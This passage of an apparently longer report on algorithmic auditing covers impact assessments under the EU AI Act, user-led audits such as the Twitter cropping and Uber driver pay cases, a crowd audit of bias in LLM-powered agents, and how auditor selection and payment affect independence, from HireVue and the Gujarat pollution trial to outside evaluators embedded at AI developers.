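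| Who gains, and who bears the errors? | The yearly figures left out claims made on paper. The corrected rates are similar for all groups. Fail, then fixed. | The city credits the tool with recovering €240,000. It suspended payments for three weeks to 1,700 households that had not been overpaid. |
| Who can contest a decision? | The rules do not cover this. | Letters do not mention the tool. Caseworkers can restart payments but cannot correct the fault with double surnames, so the same families may rank highly again next year. |

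The €240,000 comes from 300 overpayments averaging €800 each. A random selection of 2,000 claims would have uncovered 240 overpayments worth €192,000, so the tool added only €48,000. If the licence costs €90,000 a year, the city is losing money compared with random selection. The checklist auditor had no reason to make this comparison because no rule required it.

If the city had selected households at random under the same suspension rule, it would have suspended payments to 1,760 households that had not been overpaid, slightly more than it did with the tool. Most of this harm therefore comes from the city's rule, and the council could end it without changing the software.

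The checklist auditor also found that the yearly figures left out the paper claims, which the other auditor would probably not have learned from minutes and interviews. If the corrected rates had shown a large gap between ethnic groups, this would have been the most important finding in either audit. A city that can afford both audits should have both, and the second auditor should start with the first one's figures.

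### What existing assessments already ask

Parts of the power test already exist in the impact assessments that organisations complete for their own systems.

In the EU, the most important is the fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* gives the text. Before using most kinds of listed high-risk system for the first time, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its effects on people's rights. So must organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Each must describe:

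- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often it will do so
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The organisation then sends the results to the authority that supervises the market.

This covers much of the power test's third and fourth questions, but none of the six items addresses who chose the objective, whether an alternative without AI would do, or whether the organisation could leave its vendor. In similar cases the organisation may also rely on an existing assessment by the vendor. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate". *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that Article 27 does not require an assessment for every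 cloud contract or model partnership, although such deals can determine who controls a system. The paper recommends that organisations identify their alternatives, dependencies and exit options before deployment, and update the assessment if the provider changes.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the official questionnaire is still a draft. The European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu would like the template to require participation for consequential public uses and to include questions about vendor dependence and the option of not using AI. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which probably leaves little room for questions beyond those in the law. Organisations can still do more than the law requires. The *DPIA-FRIA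 Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines the fundamental rights impact assessment with the one required by data-protection law, has headings for necessity and proportionality and for the opinions of the people whose data a system uses.

The ethical impact assessment from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, deals more directly with purpose. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, it covers whether adopting AI is justified, who has a stake in the decision, and what good and bad consequences may follow. The US NIST framework also calls for organisations to document a system's intended purpose and consult relevant outsiders before deciding whether to proceed, but it is voluntary. *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, questions why developers would use the framework to reach conclusions that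 conflict with their business goals.

It is also unclear who inside an organisation should do this work. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports on interviews with privacy professionals, some of whom had carried out fundamental-rights assessments. One worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Privacy staff who hesitate to examine another team's area are unlikely to challenge the director who chose the system's objective.

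### Should auditors judge policy?

Critics object that auditors are not elected. If a council lawfully decides to look for overpayments, an accountant or a computer scientist has no authority to tell it to look for underpayments too. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept this limit, and want auditors only to report such choices and identify who is responsible for them.

An auditor can report a choice without condemning it. For example, the auditor can use minutes and interviews to confirm that the finance department chose the target and that nobody considered underpayments. Public auditors already work this way. The New York State Comptroller could call the city's enforcement of its hiring law ineffective without deciding whether the city should regulate hiring software.

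The difficulty returns when the auditor has to judge which answers are bad. Criticising the city for ignoring underpayments assumes that underpayments matter. The law often supports that assumption, for example if the benefit statute requires the city to pay each claimant the correct amount. Where the law offers no support, an auditor working under a legal mandate should report the answer and leave the verdict to the council or a court. An uninvited auditor, such as a tenants' group, can argue openly that the objective is unjust, and readers can weigh the argument.

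The objection applies to auditors who use a legal mandate to overrule lawful objectives, but not to those who ask who chose the objectives. It also applies to one of Ragnedda and Ruiu's own demands, because an auditor can report that claimants had no say in the objective, but only a legislature or the city can give them one.

### Can anyone verify and compare the findings?

Many findings about power are easier to check than error rates. Two auditors who read the same contract will normally agree on whether it forbids independent testing, but they may disagree on an impact ratio when a third of the applicants have not given their sex. Other findings depend on testimony, such as whether a manager chose a target to please the finance department. The auditor needs several witnesses or a document from the time to support these, and should say when a finding rests on only one account.

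Comparison is harder. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guidance note published by the European Commission that is not official EU policy, sets out one method for EU-funded researchers. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. They do not turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights, so a system that seriously damages privacy cannot earn a moderate overall score merely because it hardly affects free expression. Two assessors could still choose different levels for the same harm.

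Simple factual questions would be a better basis for comparison. If auditors asked 30 cities whether they could export their case records within a month, or whether their complaints staff could correct the vendor's data, a council could see how its own contract compared. Such questions do not cover informal influence, so the objection still applies to less visible kinds of power.

### When a broad audit becomes a vague one

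The best-supported objection to broad audits is that they give auditors more ways to avoid contentious issues. The AI Now Institute warned in 2023 that the EU's Digital Services Act left "enormous discretion" to limit audits of systemic risks to the issues that least threatened the audited company. The first audits under the Act largely confirmed this, as auditors adopted Meta's own definitions and skipped some of the most contested duties. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

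AI Now contrasts these audits with narrower inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. Investigators in that case had a clear legal standard to test against and could consider other evidence, including testimony from company executives. This is a good argument against open-ended mandates, but it also suggests that an auditor can examine an organisation's conduct without losing focus. The institute sees more promise in "governance audits", which a group of British regulators proposed. In these audits, companies document who designs, manages and oversees their algorithms.

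The power test is narrower than a review of "systemic risk", but its questions are still vague enough to allow empty answers. A city could simply reply that "a cross-departmental steering group" defined the problem. The remedy is to split each question into criteria, as conformity auditors do, and require a name, a date and a document for each answer. A vendor could then learn to produce the right documents, as Power would predict. Following real complaints and asking staff to work without the tool would make it harder to pass on documents alone, because these checks could reveal, for example, that a caseworker cannot correct a surname.

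More fundamentally, AI Now argues that audits of any kind can entrench the technology industry's power by drawing attention away from structural reforms. The power test cannot fully answer this criticism. An auditor may find that a city has no practical way to leave its vendor, but if only one company sells a suitable tool, a better contract will give the city little bargaining power. AI Now also warns that many proposals for broader audits place the main burden on those with the fewest resources, such as researchers and the communities a system harms. It adds that people may mistake those communities' participation for democratic control.

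## How affected people find harms that auditors miss

An auditor will check how the housing-benefit tool treats double surnames only if somebody has suggested that surnames might matter. The families whom the tool repeatedly ranked near the top could have suggested this as soon as they compared their cases. If nobody raises a harm during harm discovery, the first stage of an audit, it will probably stay hidden however good the later tests are.

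### A stage with few tools

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at what help auditors can get at each stage. They interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who conduct audits or build audit tools, and catalogued 390 tools, including software, checklists, guidebooks and databases.

| What the tools help auditors do | Number of tools |
|---|---|
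| Set and manage standards | 184 |
| Analyse performance | 116 |
| Discover harms | 43 |
| Collect data independently | 42 |
| Campaign for a response | 13 |
| Use access that the operator provides | 12 |
| Communicate results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. Of the tools for standards, 75 were statements of principle and the like, while only six helped affected people take part in setting the standards.

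A count of tools is a rough guide to need, since finding harms may depend more on conversation than on software. The search was also in English and found mostly Western tools. But the interviews support the same conclusion. Many of the auditors knew they should involve the people a system affects but lacked the means. Outside auditors often don't know which organisations use AI. Public databases of AI incidents help a little, though they mostly record harms that have already happened, often from second-hand reports.

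Technically skilled teams can still miss harms. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After the release, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Shen and colleagues think formal audits miss such harms partly because some appear only in a particular social setting, or when people use a system in ways its makers did not expect. Auditors may also lack the background to recognise a harm when they see one, as when someone who has never been inside a mosque might consider "church" a minor error.

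### Users who test a system together

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" when people notice a fault during normal use of a system and start to investigate it. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. In a typical case, a user discovers a fault by chance and tells others. The user and the others propose explanations and test them, and sometimes the company changes the system.

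In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of a video call that showed him beside a colleague with darker skin. Twitter automatically cropped large images for its previews, and this preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so the user exchanged the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

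The tie test was a decent experiment because it changed one feature and held the rest constant. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it and had missed the problem. After the users' tests, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give people more control over their previews.

However, the attention that an everyday audit attracts is a poor guide to whether the fault is real. A year and a half earlier, another user had noticed the same software cutting off the heads of two women in a picture but not those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in and nothing changed, and Shen and colleagues cannot fully explain why the two cases went differently. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher later confirmed it, but the case got little publicity.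 Small businesses got far more publicity when they claimed that Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising, but they filed lawsuits for years without ever proving it.

Vecchione and colleagues also describe the case of the Apple Card. In 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and many others reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple. This was still a reasonable use of an everyday audit, because the complaints gave the regulator something to examine and did not have to prove the case.

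### Letting a non-specialist audit a whole model

One person can test a few dozen images or comments. To make a general claim about a system, an auditor may need judgements on thousands of its outputs, which is too much work for a volunteer. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel to reduce this work and tried it on Perspective API, software that publishers use to flag "toxic" comments.

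Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a person can audit Perspective using IndieLabel. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the borderline. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model of the auditor's opinions and predicts how they would rate a much larger set. A few ratings are enough because Perspective's own training data include different people's individual ratings of each comment, and the auditor's answers show whose judgement theirs resembles. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where Perspective's ratings differ from their predicted ones, selects examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

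Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already reported, along with some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. The participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a comment used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed however it was used. Developers need to know about this disagreement because no setting of the software will satisfy everyone.

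The method's predictions may be poor if nobody who rated the training data shared the auditor's outlook. This is most likely to happen with auditors from small communities, whose views an audit most needs. The auditor can rate more comments to improve the model, and should check the examples before reporting them.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, and observes that earlier work had mostly supported individual users rather than specific communities and the harms they experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects people's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. A benchmark might score an answer as correct even though the person who asked could not use it. WeAudit, a platform that researchers designed with users and industry practitioners, is meant to get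 users' findings to developers in a form they can act on.

### How Uber drivers audited their pay

Workers also have another reason to audit together: an algorithm that sets pay may look reasonable on any one job. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with Uber drivers in the UK and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

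Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could not see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask, so they could not work out Uber's share of a trip.

The drivers got round this with data-protection law, which lets people in the UK and the EU demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to make these requests for them, and 258 volunteered the data they received, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

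Each reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 poorly organised files. The researchers worked in the non-profit's office to find out what the fields meant, and checked their interpretations with drivers and organisers. They wrote a program to clean and join the files. It ran on one laptop that only one senior staff member could use. For the full analysis, the researchers received data without names or contact details. The driver numbers were scrambled so that the non-profit could trace them back to a person but the researchers could not.

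Next, they drew some simple charts and took them to a session with 15 drivers, led jointly by a researcher and an organiser. The drivers helped to decide what was worth measuring. They cared about the trend in their monthly pay, partly because it could warn them when to look for other work. They also valued seeing hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, whereas an employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. If a driver earns £100 in an eight-hour shift that includes three hours of waiting, the hourly pay is £20 by Uber's definition and £12.50 by the tribunal's. An auditor who used only Uber's definition would have missed the drivers' complaint that their waiting time wasn't counted.

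The audit's final four questions were about pay, Uber's share of fares, waiting time, and how predictable the work was. In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median share rose, and Uber took as much as half the fare on some trips. Passengers paid more, while most drivers earned less per hour, even by Uber's definition. They also waited longer for jobs, and it became harder to predict a new trip's pay from their earlier trips.

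The drivers were volunteers in contact with a campaigning organisation, so they may not be typical. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes in those years, such as the number of drivers competing for work. But the trip records came from Uber, so a driver's grievances could not have changed the figures.

Workers at the US delivery company Shipt had no such records to request. The company used to pay $5 plus 7.5% of the order, according to the campaign page *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, but in 2020 it introduced an undisclosed formula. Workers began saving screenshots of their pay and entering them in spreadsheets. This led to a text-message chatbot that pooled data from 140 workers, which Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*. Average pay per order had risen, yet 41% of the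 workers had taken an unannounced pay cut. If six workers gained $2 an order and four lost $1, for example, the average would still rise by 80 cents. Gizmodo reported that the share earning less later reached 60%.

Calacci and Pentland warn that even where the law lets workers request data, companies often respond poorly, and the records contain only what management chose to collect. Workers can avoid these problems by gathering data independently, but most groups don't have the time or skills.

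### Which biases a crowd wants investigated

People who find harms by chance will miss those that are spread thinly over many small decisions. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such harms systematically and then asked the public which ones mattered. They studied AI agents, programs that use a language model to make choices and carry out tasks for someone.

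The researchers took their situations from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what Americans do all day into 17 categories and 465 activities. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then answered as 20 invented personas from each group. The researchers measured bias as the gap between the groups most and least likely to take an option. In one scenario, all the personas in four of the five ideological groups completed the census online, but only 25% of the very conservative ones did, so the gap was 0.75.

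The team kept 506 cases in which the gap was statistically significant. When a scenario failed this test, the model could write a new one, up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, up to about 19% of pairings with no real bias could pass by chance (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19), so some of the cases may be flukes. Most are probably real, because two other models put the groups in broadly the same order in more than 92% of the 306 cases the researchers reran. The search does not show how common such bias is, since the model could try new scenarios until one showed it.

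Then 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of those 306 cases, picking the one in each pair that deserved priority for review. The size of the gap barely correlated with their priorities for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). The correlation was higher for political ideology (0.26), but size still accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The type of activity also explained little. People gave more weight to cases with high stakes and to cases in which every member of a group made the same choice, which they saw as stereotyping. In their written reasons, some also favored situations that most people face. One participant chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

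This is a problem for audits that rank disparities by the size of a ratio, as New York's hiring audits encourage readers to do. The participants' comments suggest an explanation. Many thought race should play no part in the choice, so a small gap could seem as objectionable as a large one. They found political differences easier to accept and objected only when the gap was large.

The crowd's judgement also had serious faults. When participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Their combined choices did separate 70 cases from the rest, compared with about 17 expected from random choices. Some participants also judged cases by whether they matched their own stereotypes. When the male personas called a child's caregiver more often than the female personas did, one participant objected that "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".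 Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity. In one of these, every non-binary persona avoided a preprinted name tag, and several people found this believable.

### What the civil-rights audits did with communities

These 500 people were a paid online panel, asked to rank cases that a machine had found. The early civil-rights audits gave communities a much larger part. In the "community self-surveys" that Vecchione and colleagues describe, residents organised the whole study and collected the data, with training and support from researchers. Some groups later discussed the results with the businesses they had tested. The partnership was as much an aim as the published report.

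Academics later lost interest in such partnerships, which took a lot of resources and did little for their careers, and turned to fictitious applications. Vecchione and colleagues, drawing on work by the scholars Cherry and Bendick, show that audits lost first-hand accounts when they stopped involving communities. The early audits produced "both stories and statistics" because a person who had been refused a flat could describe the refusal to a newspaper or a council, which an invented applicant cannot do.

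The later studies also became less able to identify who was discriminating. In a paired test, two applicants who differ only in race approach the same landlord, so the community learns something about that landlord. Many modern studies send each applicant to a different landlord and compare averages. That can prove discrimination in a city without identifying anyone who discriminates, which Cherry and Bendick call "villainy without villains". Audits of algorithms can more easily identify who is responsible, because they usually examine a system with a known owner. But they too have often left out the community, and Vecchione and colleagues repeat a warning that fairness research can turn people's experience of discrimination into an abstract exercise.

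### Four difficulties, and what can be done about them

People who take part in an audit may not represent everyone the system affects. Twitter's critics were active Twitter users, and Uber's critics were in touch with organisers. A larger sample won't necessarily help. If ten of 500 participants are non-binary, even a unanimous view among them will barely change an overall ranking. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting from the communities that the cases concern and reporting dissenting interpretations alongside the totals. This is the right approach for finding harms, because one person noticing a fault is enough to justify a test.

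Another difficulty is that the work can be unpaid, as it was when Twitter's users found a harm that the company's own testing had missed. *FairFare* (2025), an audit of ride-hailing pay, warns that researchers burden community groups by asking them to produce and maintain data, and that most participatory audits give these groups little say in the design. The obvious remedy is to pay people. Alexander and colleagues paid about $19 an hour, and Twitter later opened its cropping software to a "bug bounty", which rewards people for reporting faults. But Shen and colleagues point out that people who sign up for paid panels do not necessarily resemble a system's users. It may be fairer to pay the affected people and also give them results they can use. *FairFare* designed its audit with labour organisations that wanted to write transparency legislation, and presented the findings in a form that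 helped them do so.

Critics also object, correctly, that a collection of complaints is not a sample, and a company can easily dismiss it. Complaints show that a harm can happen and suggest where to look, but they don't show how often it happens. Vecchione and colleagues suggest letting communities find the problem and researchers then test it systematically. For the benefits tool, a tenants' group might collect a dozen accounts from families with two surnames. The tool sends 5% of all claims to investigators, so an auditor who sampled 400 claims from such families would expect about 20 to have been sent, if the families' circumstances were otherwise typical. If the auditor found 60, the city could no longer dismiss the accounts as anecdotes. Joy Buolamwini's research followed this order. After face-analysis software failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask, she measured how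 well commercial products worked on people of different genders and skin tones.

The hardest problem is consultation that changes nothing, as when Amsterdam heard welfare recipients' objections and started the pilot anyway. Some auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people only for appearances. They wanted affected people to be paid fairly and to help develop systems as well as audit them. To guard against empty consultation, an organisation can state beforehand who will respond to each finding, by when, and what participants may publish if they are dissatisfied with the response.

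Affected people are in a stronger position if they hold the evidence themselves. Worker Info Exchange did not need Uber's permission to ask its questions or publish its findings, but it could not make Uber change anything. Michelle Lam, who led the work on IndieLabel, told Stanford HAI that people who audit without a company's cooperation have to rely on public pressure.

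## Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

Unlike Worker Info Exchange, most auditors with close access to a system depend on the organisation they examine. It employs them or pays their fee, and it may also decide what they can see and publish.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. They concluded that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has few obligations once it receives the report.

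The vendor of the housing-benefit tool could influence an audit in all these ways without asking anyone to lie. It could choose a firm that has never failed a client, limit the contract to selection rates by sex and ethnic group, and keep the right to approve the published summary. The report could then be accurate but still leave out the families with two surnames.

### What an in-house auditor can do

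In-house auditors depend most on the organisation they examine, but they also have the most access to it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a process for them called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the team worked at Google. They illustrate the process with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens for child abuse.

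In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles the company has promised to follow and whom it could hurt. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment before they do much with the software. In the mapping stage, they find out who worked on the system, interview them and start a list of the ways it could fail. For the child-abuse tool, a false positive may separate a family and a false negative may leave a child in danger. The smile detector could fail for autistic people or people from cultures with different smiling habits, even though it looks harmless.

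The auditors then collect the documentation on the data and the model. The smile detector's training photographs came from a public set in which 77.8% of the people were 45 or younger, so auditors who read the documentation know to test older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them. In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles and either agree on repairs with the product team or recommend that the company abandon the product.

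Outside auditors can seldom do most of what in-house auditors do, because they usually arrive after release, when the system has already affected people, and often see only its outputs. An in-house auditor can trace a fault to the training data or an engineer's decision while it is still easy to correct. Documents from an internal audit can also help outside auditors later.

The main weakness is that the company writes the principles and receives the findings. Two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Both left within 13 months of presenting the paper, amid a dispute over research critical of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned and Mitchell had broken its code of conduct. *Outsider Oversight* treats the episode as a conflict of interest, because the technology they had criticised became central to Google's plans.

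Companies can give their auditors some protection. In finance, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to records and staff, and the head of internal audit decides how they work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a similar role for a chief audit executive, who would combine in-house staff with outside specialists and control how much confidential information each of them sees. This would make it harder for a product manager to suppress a finding, though the company's leadership could still do so.

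### HireVue: a commissioned audit and its press release

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates, sometimes from recorded video interviews. Critics had attacked it for analysing candidates' faces. The company hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, and in January 2021 it announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also said it had stopped using facial analysis.

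The audit was much narrower than the announcement suggested. According to *Outsider Oversight*, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of only one HireVue assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue controlled the scope and released the results through its own public relations channels. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read it, wrote in *Fast Company* that it did not support a general claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit did not cover the facial analysis that drew much of the criticism.

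ORCAA may have done what its contract required, and a review of one product's documentation can be useful to the company that orders it. The problem was that ORCAA answered a different question from the one HireVue's customers and job applicants cared about, and the confidentiality terms made this difficult to see. If ORCAA had been free to publish its own summary, with the scope in the first paragraph, the press release would have been easy to correct.

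Pymetrics, another vendor of hiring tools, agreed to what its auditors called a "cooperative audit", in which it helped frame the questions. *Outsider Oversight* holds that this compromised the auditors' independence. But the Northeastern University team saw the source code and published a full paper, so readers could at least judge whether the auditors had asked the right questions.

A company that chooses its auditor and controls publication can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a careful auditor has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault and a 40% chance of missing it. If the company privately commissions four audits and publishes only the most favourable, the chance that at least one auditor misses the fault is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%, assuming they work independently. In New York, auditors have described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post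 it.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how payment and selection affect auditors comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

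The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technicians returned to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Technicians also took readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both.

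Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant's pollution as within the limit. The same auditors reported more truthfully when they worked under the new rules, so the difference did not come from hiring better people.

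Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

A simple calculation suggests why the parts of the reform support each other. Suppose an auditor saves €1,000 by inventing a reading and earns another €4,000 because the client renews the contract in return. If technicians repeat one reading in five and always detect an invented one, the penalty must exceed €25,000 (5,000 / 0.2) to make cheating unprofitable. With random assignment, the client cannot offer the renewal, so any penalty above €5,000 (1,000 / 0.2) is enough.

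### How far the result transfers to AI

*Outsider Oversight* cites the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the firms they audit do not pay them. That claim is slightly too specific, because the trial changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. But research in other fields has similar findings. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations that can sell other services to drivers are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

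The result probably applies best to conformity audits that calculate a number from existing records. A city could assign auditors to employers at random, pay them from a levy, and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the impact ratios. This recalculation would probably expose an audit based on random numbers.

This approach transfers less well where there is no agreed way to measure the harm. A technician can check a reading by putting another probe in the same chimney, but two competent, honest teams can disagree about whether a language model would help someone build a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* observes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to construct. Back-checks would still be useful, but mostly for showing how uncertain the result was.

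Random assignment also needs a supply of roughly interchangeable auditors. A new auditor might need months just to understand how a large platform handles housing advertisements. *Outsider Oversight* finds mixed evidence on making financial auditors rotate between clients, because auditors who stay longer learn more about the client but also grow friendlier towards it.

The Gujarat trial also depended on a regulator that could punish a plant when an audit accurately reported too much pollution. Under New York's hiring law, an accurately reported impact ratio of 0.3 breaks no rule. The Gujarat auditors also had a fixed list of pollutants to measure, so the reform only had to stop them from lying about the results. HireVue's auditor needed a wider scope, and paying an auditor like HireVue's from a central fund would change little unless someone other than the company also set the scope.

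### Accreditation, oversight boards and public auditors

The most direct remedy is to put a third party between the company and the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. Small organisations need this most. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. The industry might still pay into a common fund, but no single company could withdraw the money after a bad report.

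Accreditation requires auditors to prove their competence to an official body before they can work. *Outsider Oversight* found it in every scheme it surveyed in which the audited organisation chose and paid an outside auditor. In *Going pro?*, which discusses how AI assurance might become a profession, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) describe the field as still fragmented and ad hoc. A register of accredited auditors would help a city avoid one who does not understand false positive rates, but it would not remove a competent auditor's reasons to please a client. Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, had the necessary credentials, but it also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client.

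After Enron's collapse, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a similar board for AI, which could discipline auditors who break the rules, decide whether they must rotate, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. This is probably the most valuable of the proposals, because a board can examine an auditor's completed work, while accreditation is based mostly on qualifications.

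Legal liability could have a similar effect, but it might also narrow the audits. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, records one commenter's view that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor who could be sued over a wrong answer will prefer confirming that a risk assessment exists to judging its quality.

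Public auditors avoid the commercial conflict, but they can still overlook a harm or lack the staff to find it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after Joy Buolamwini's audit drew attention to them, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than White men to be misidentified. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical AI, has largely relied on companies' own tests on limited historical data.

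Accreditation could also let the largest accountancy firms dominate the market, since they can most easily afford the paperwork. EY, one of these firms, argues in a publication on AI assessments that they must be "more than checklists" and that professionals with the right skills and ethics should lead them. EY has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its audits of Facebook under the Digital Services Act often fell short of the standard it sets. Large firms have procedures for managing conflicts of interest and are less likely to go bankrupt if a client leaves, but they also sell many other services to the companies they would audit. A sensible register would admit small specialist groups at low cost and bar all auditors from selling consultancy to the companies they audit.

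Expertise is another reason not to leave the work to accountants alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, developers of the most capable AI systems began to embed outside assessors in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access like that of Anthropic's employees. Six METR staff received this access. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to the safety of its Claude models because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to study the evidence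 and report their reasoning. It adds that evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR publishes its own reports. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

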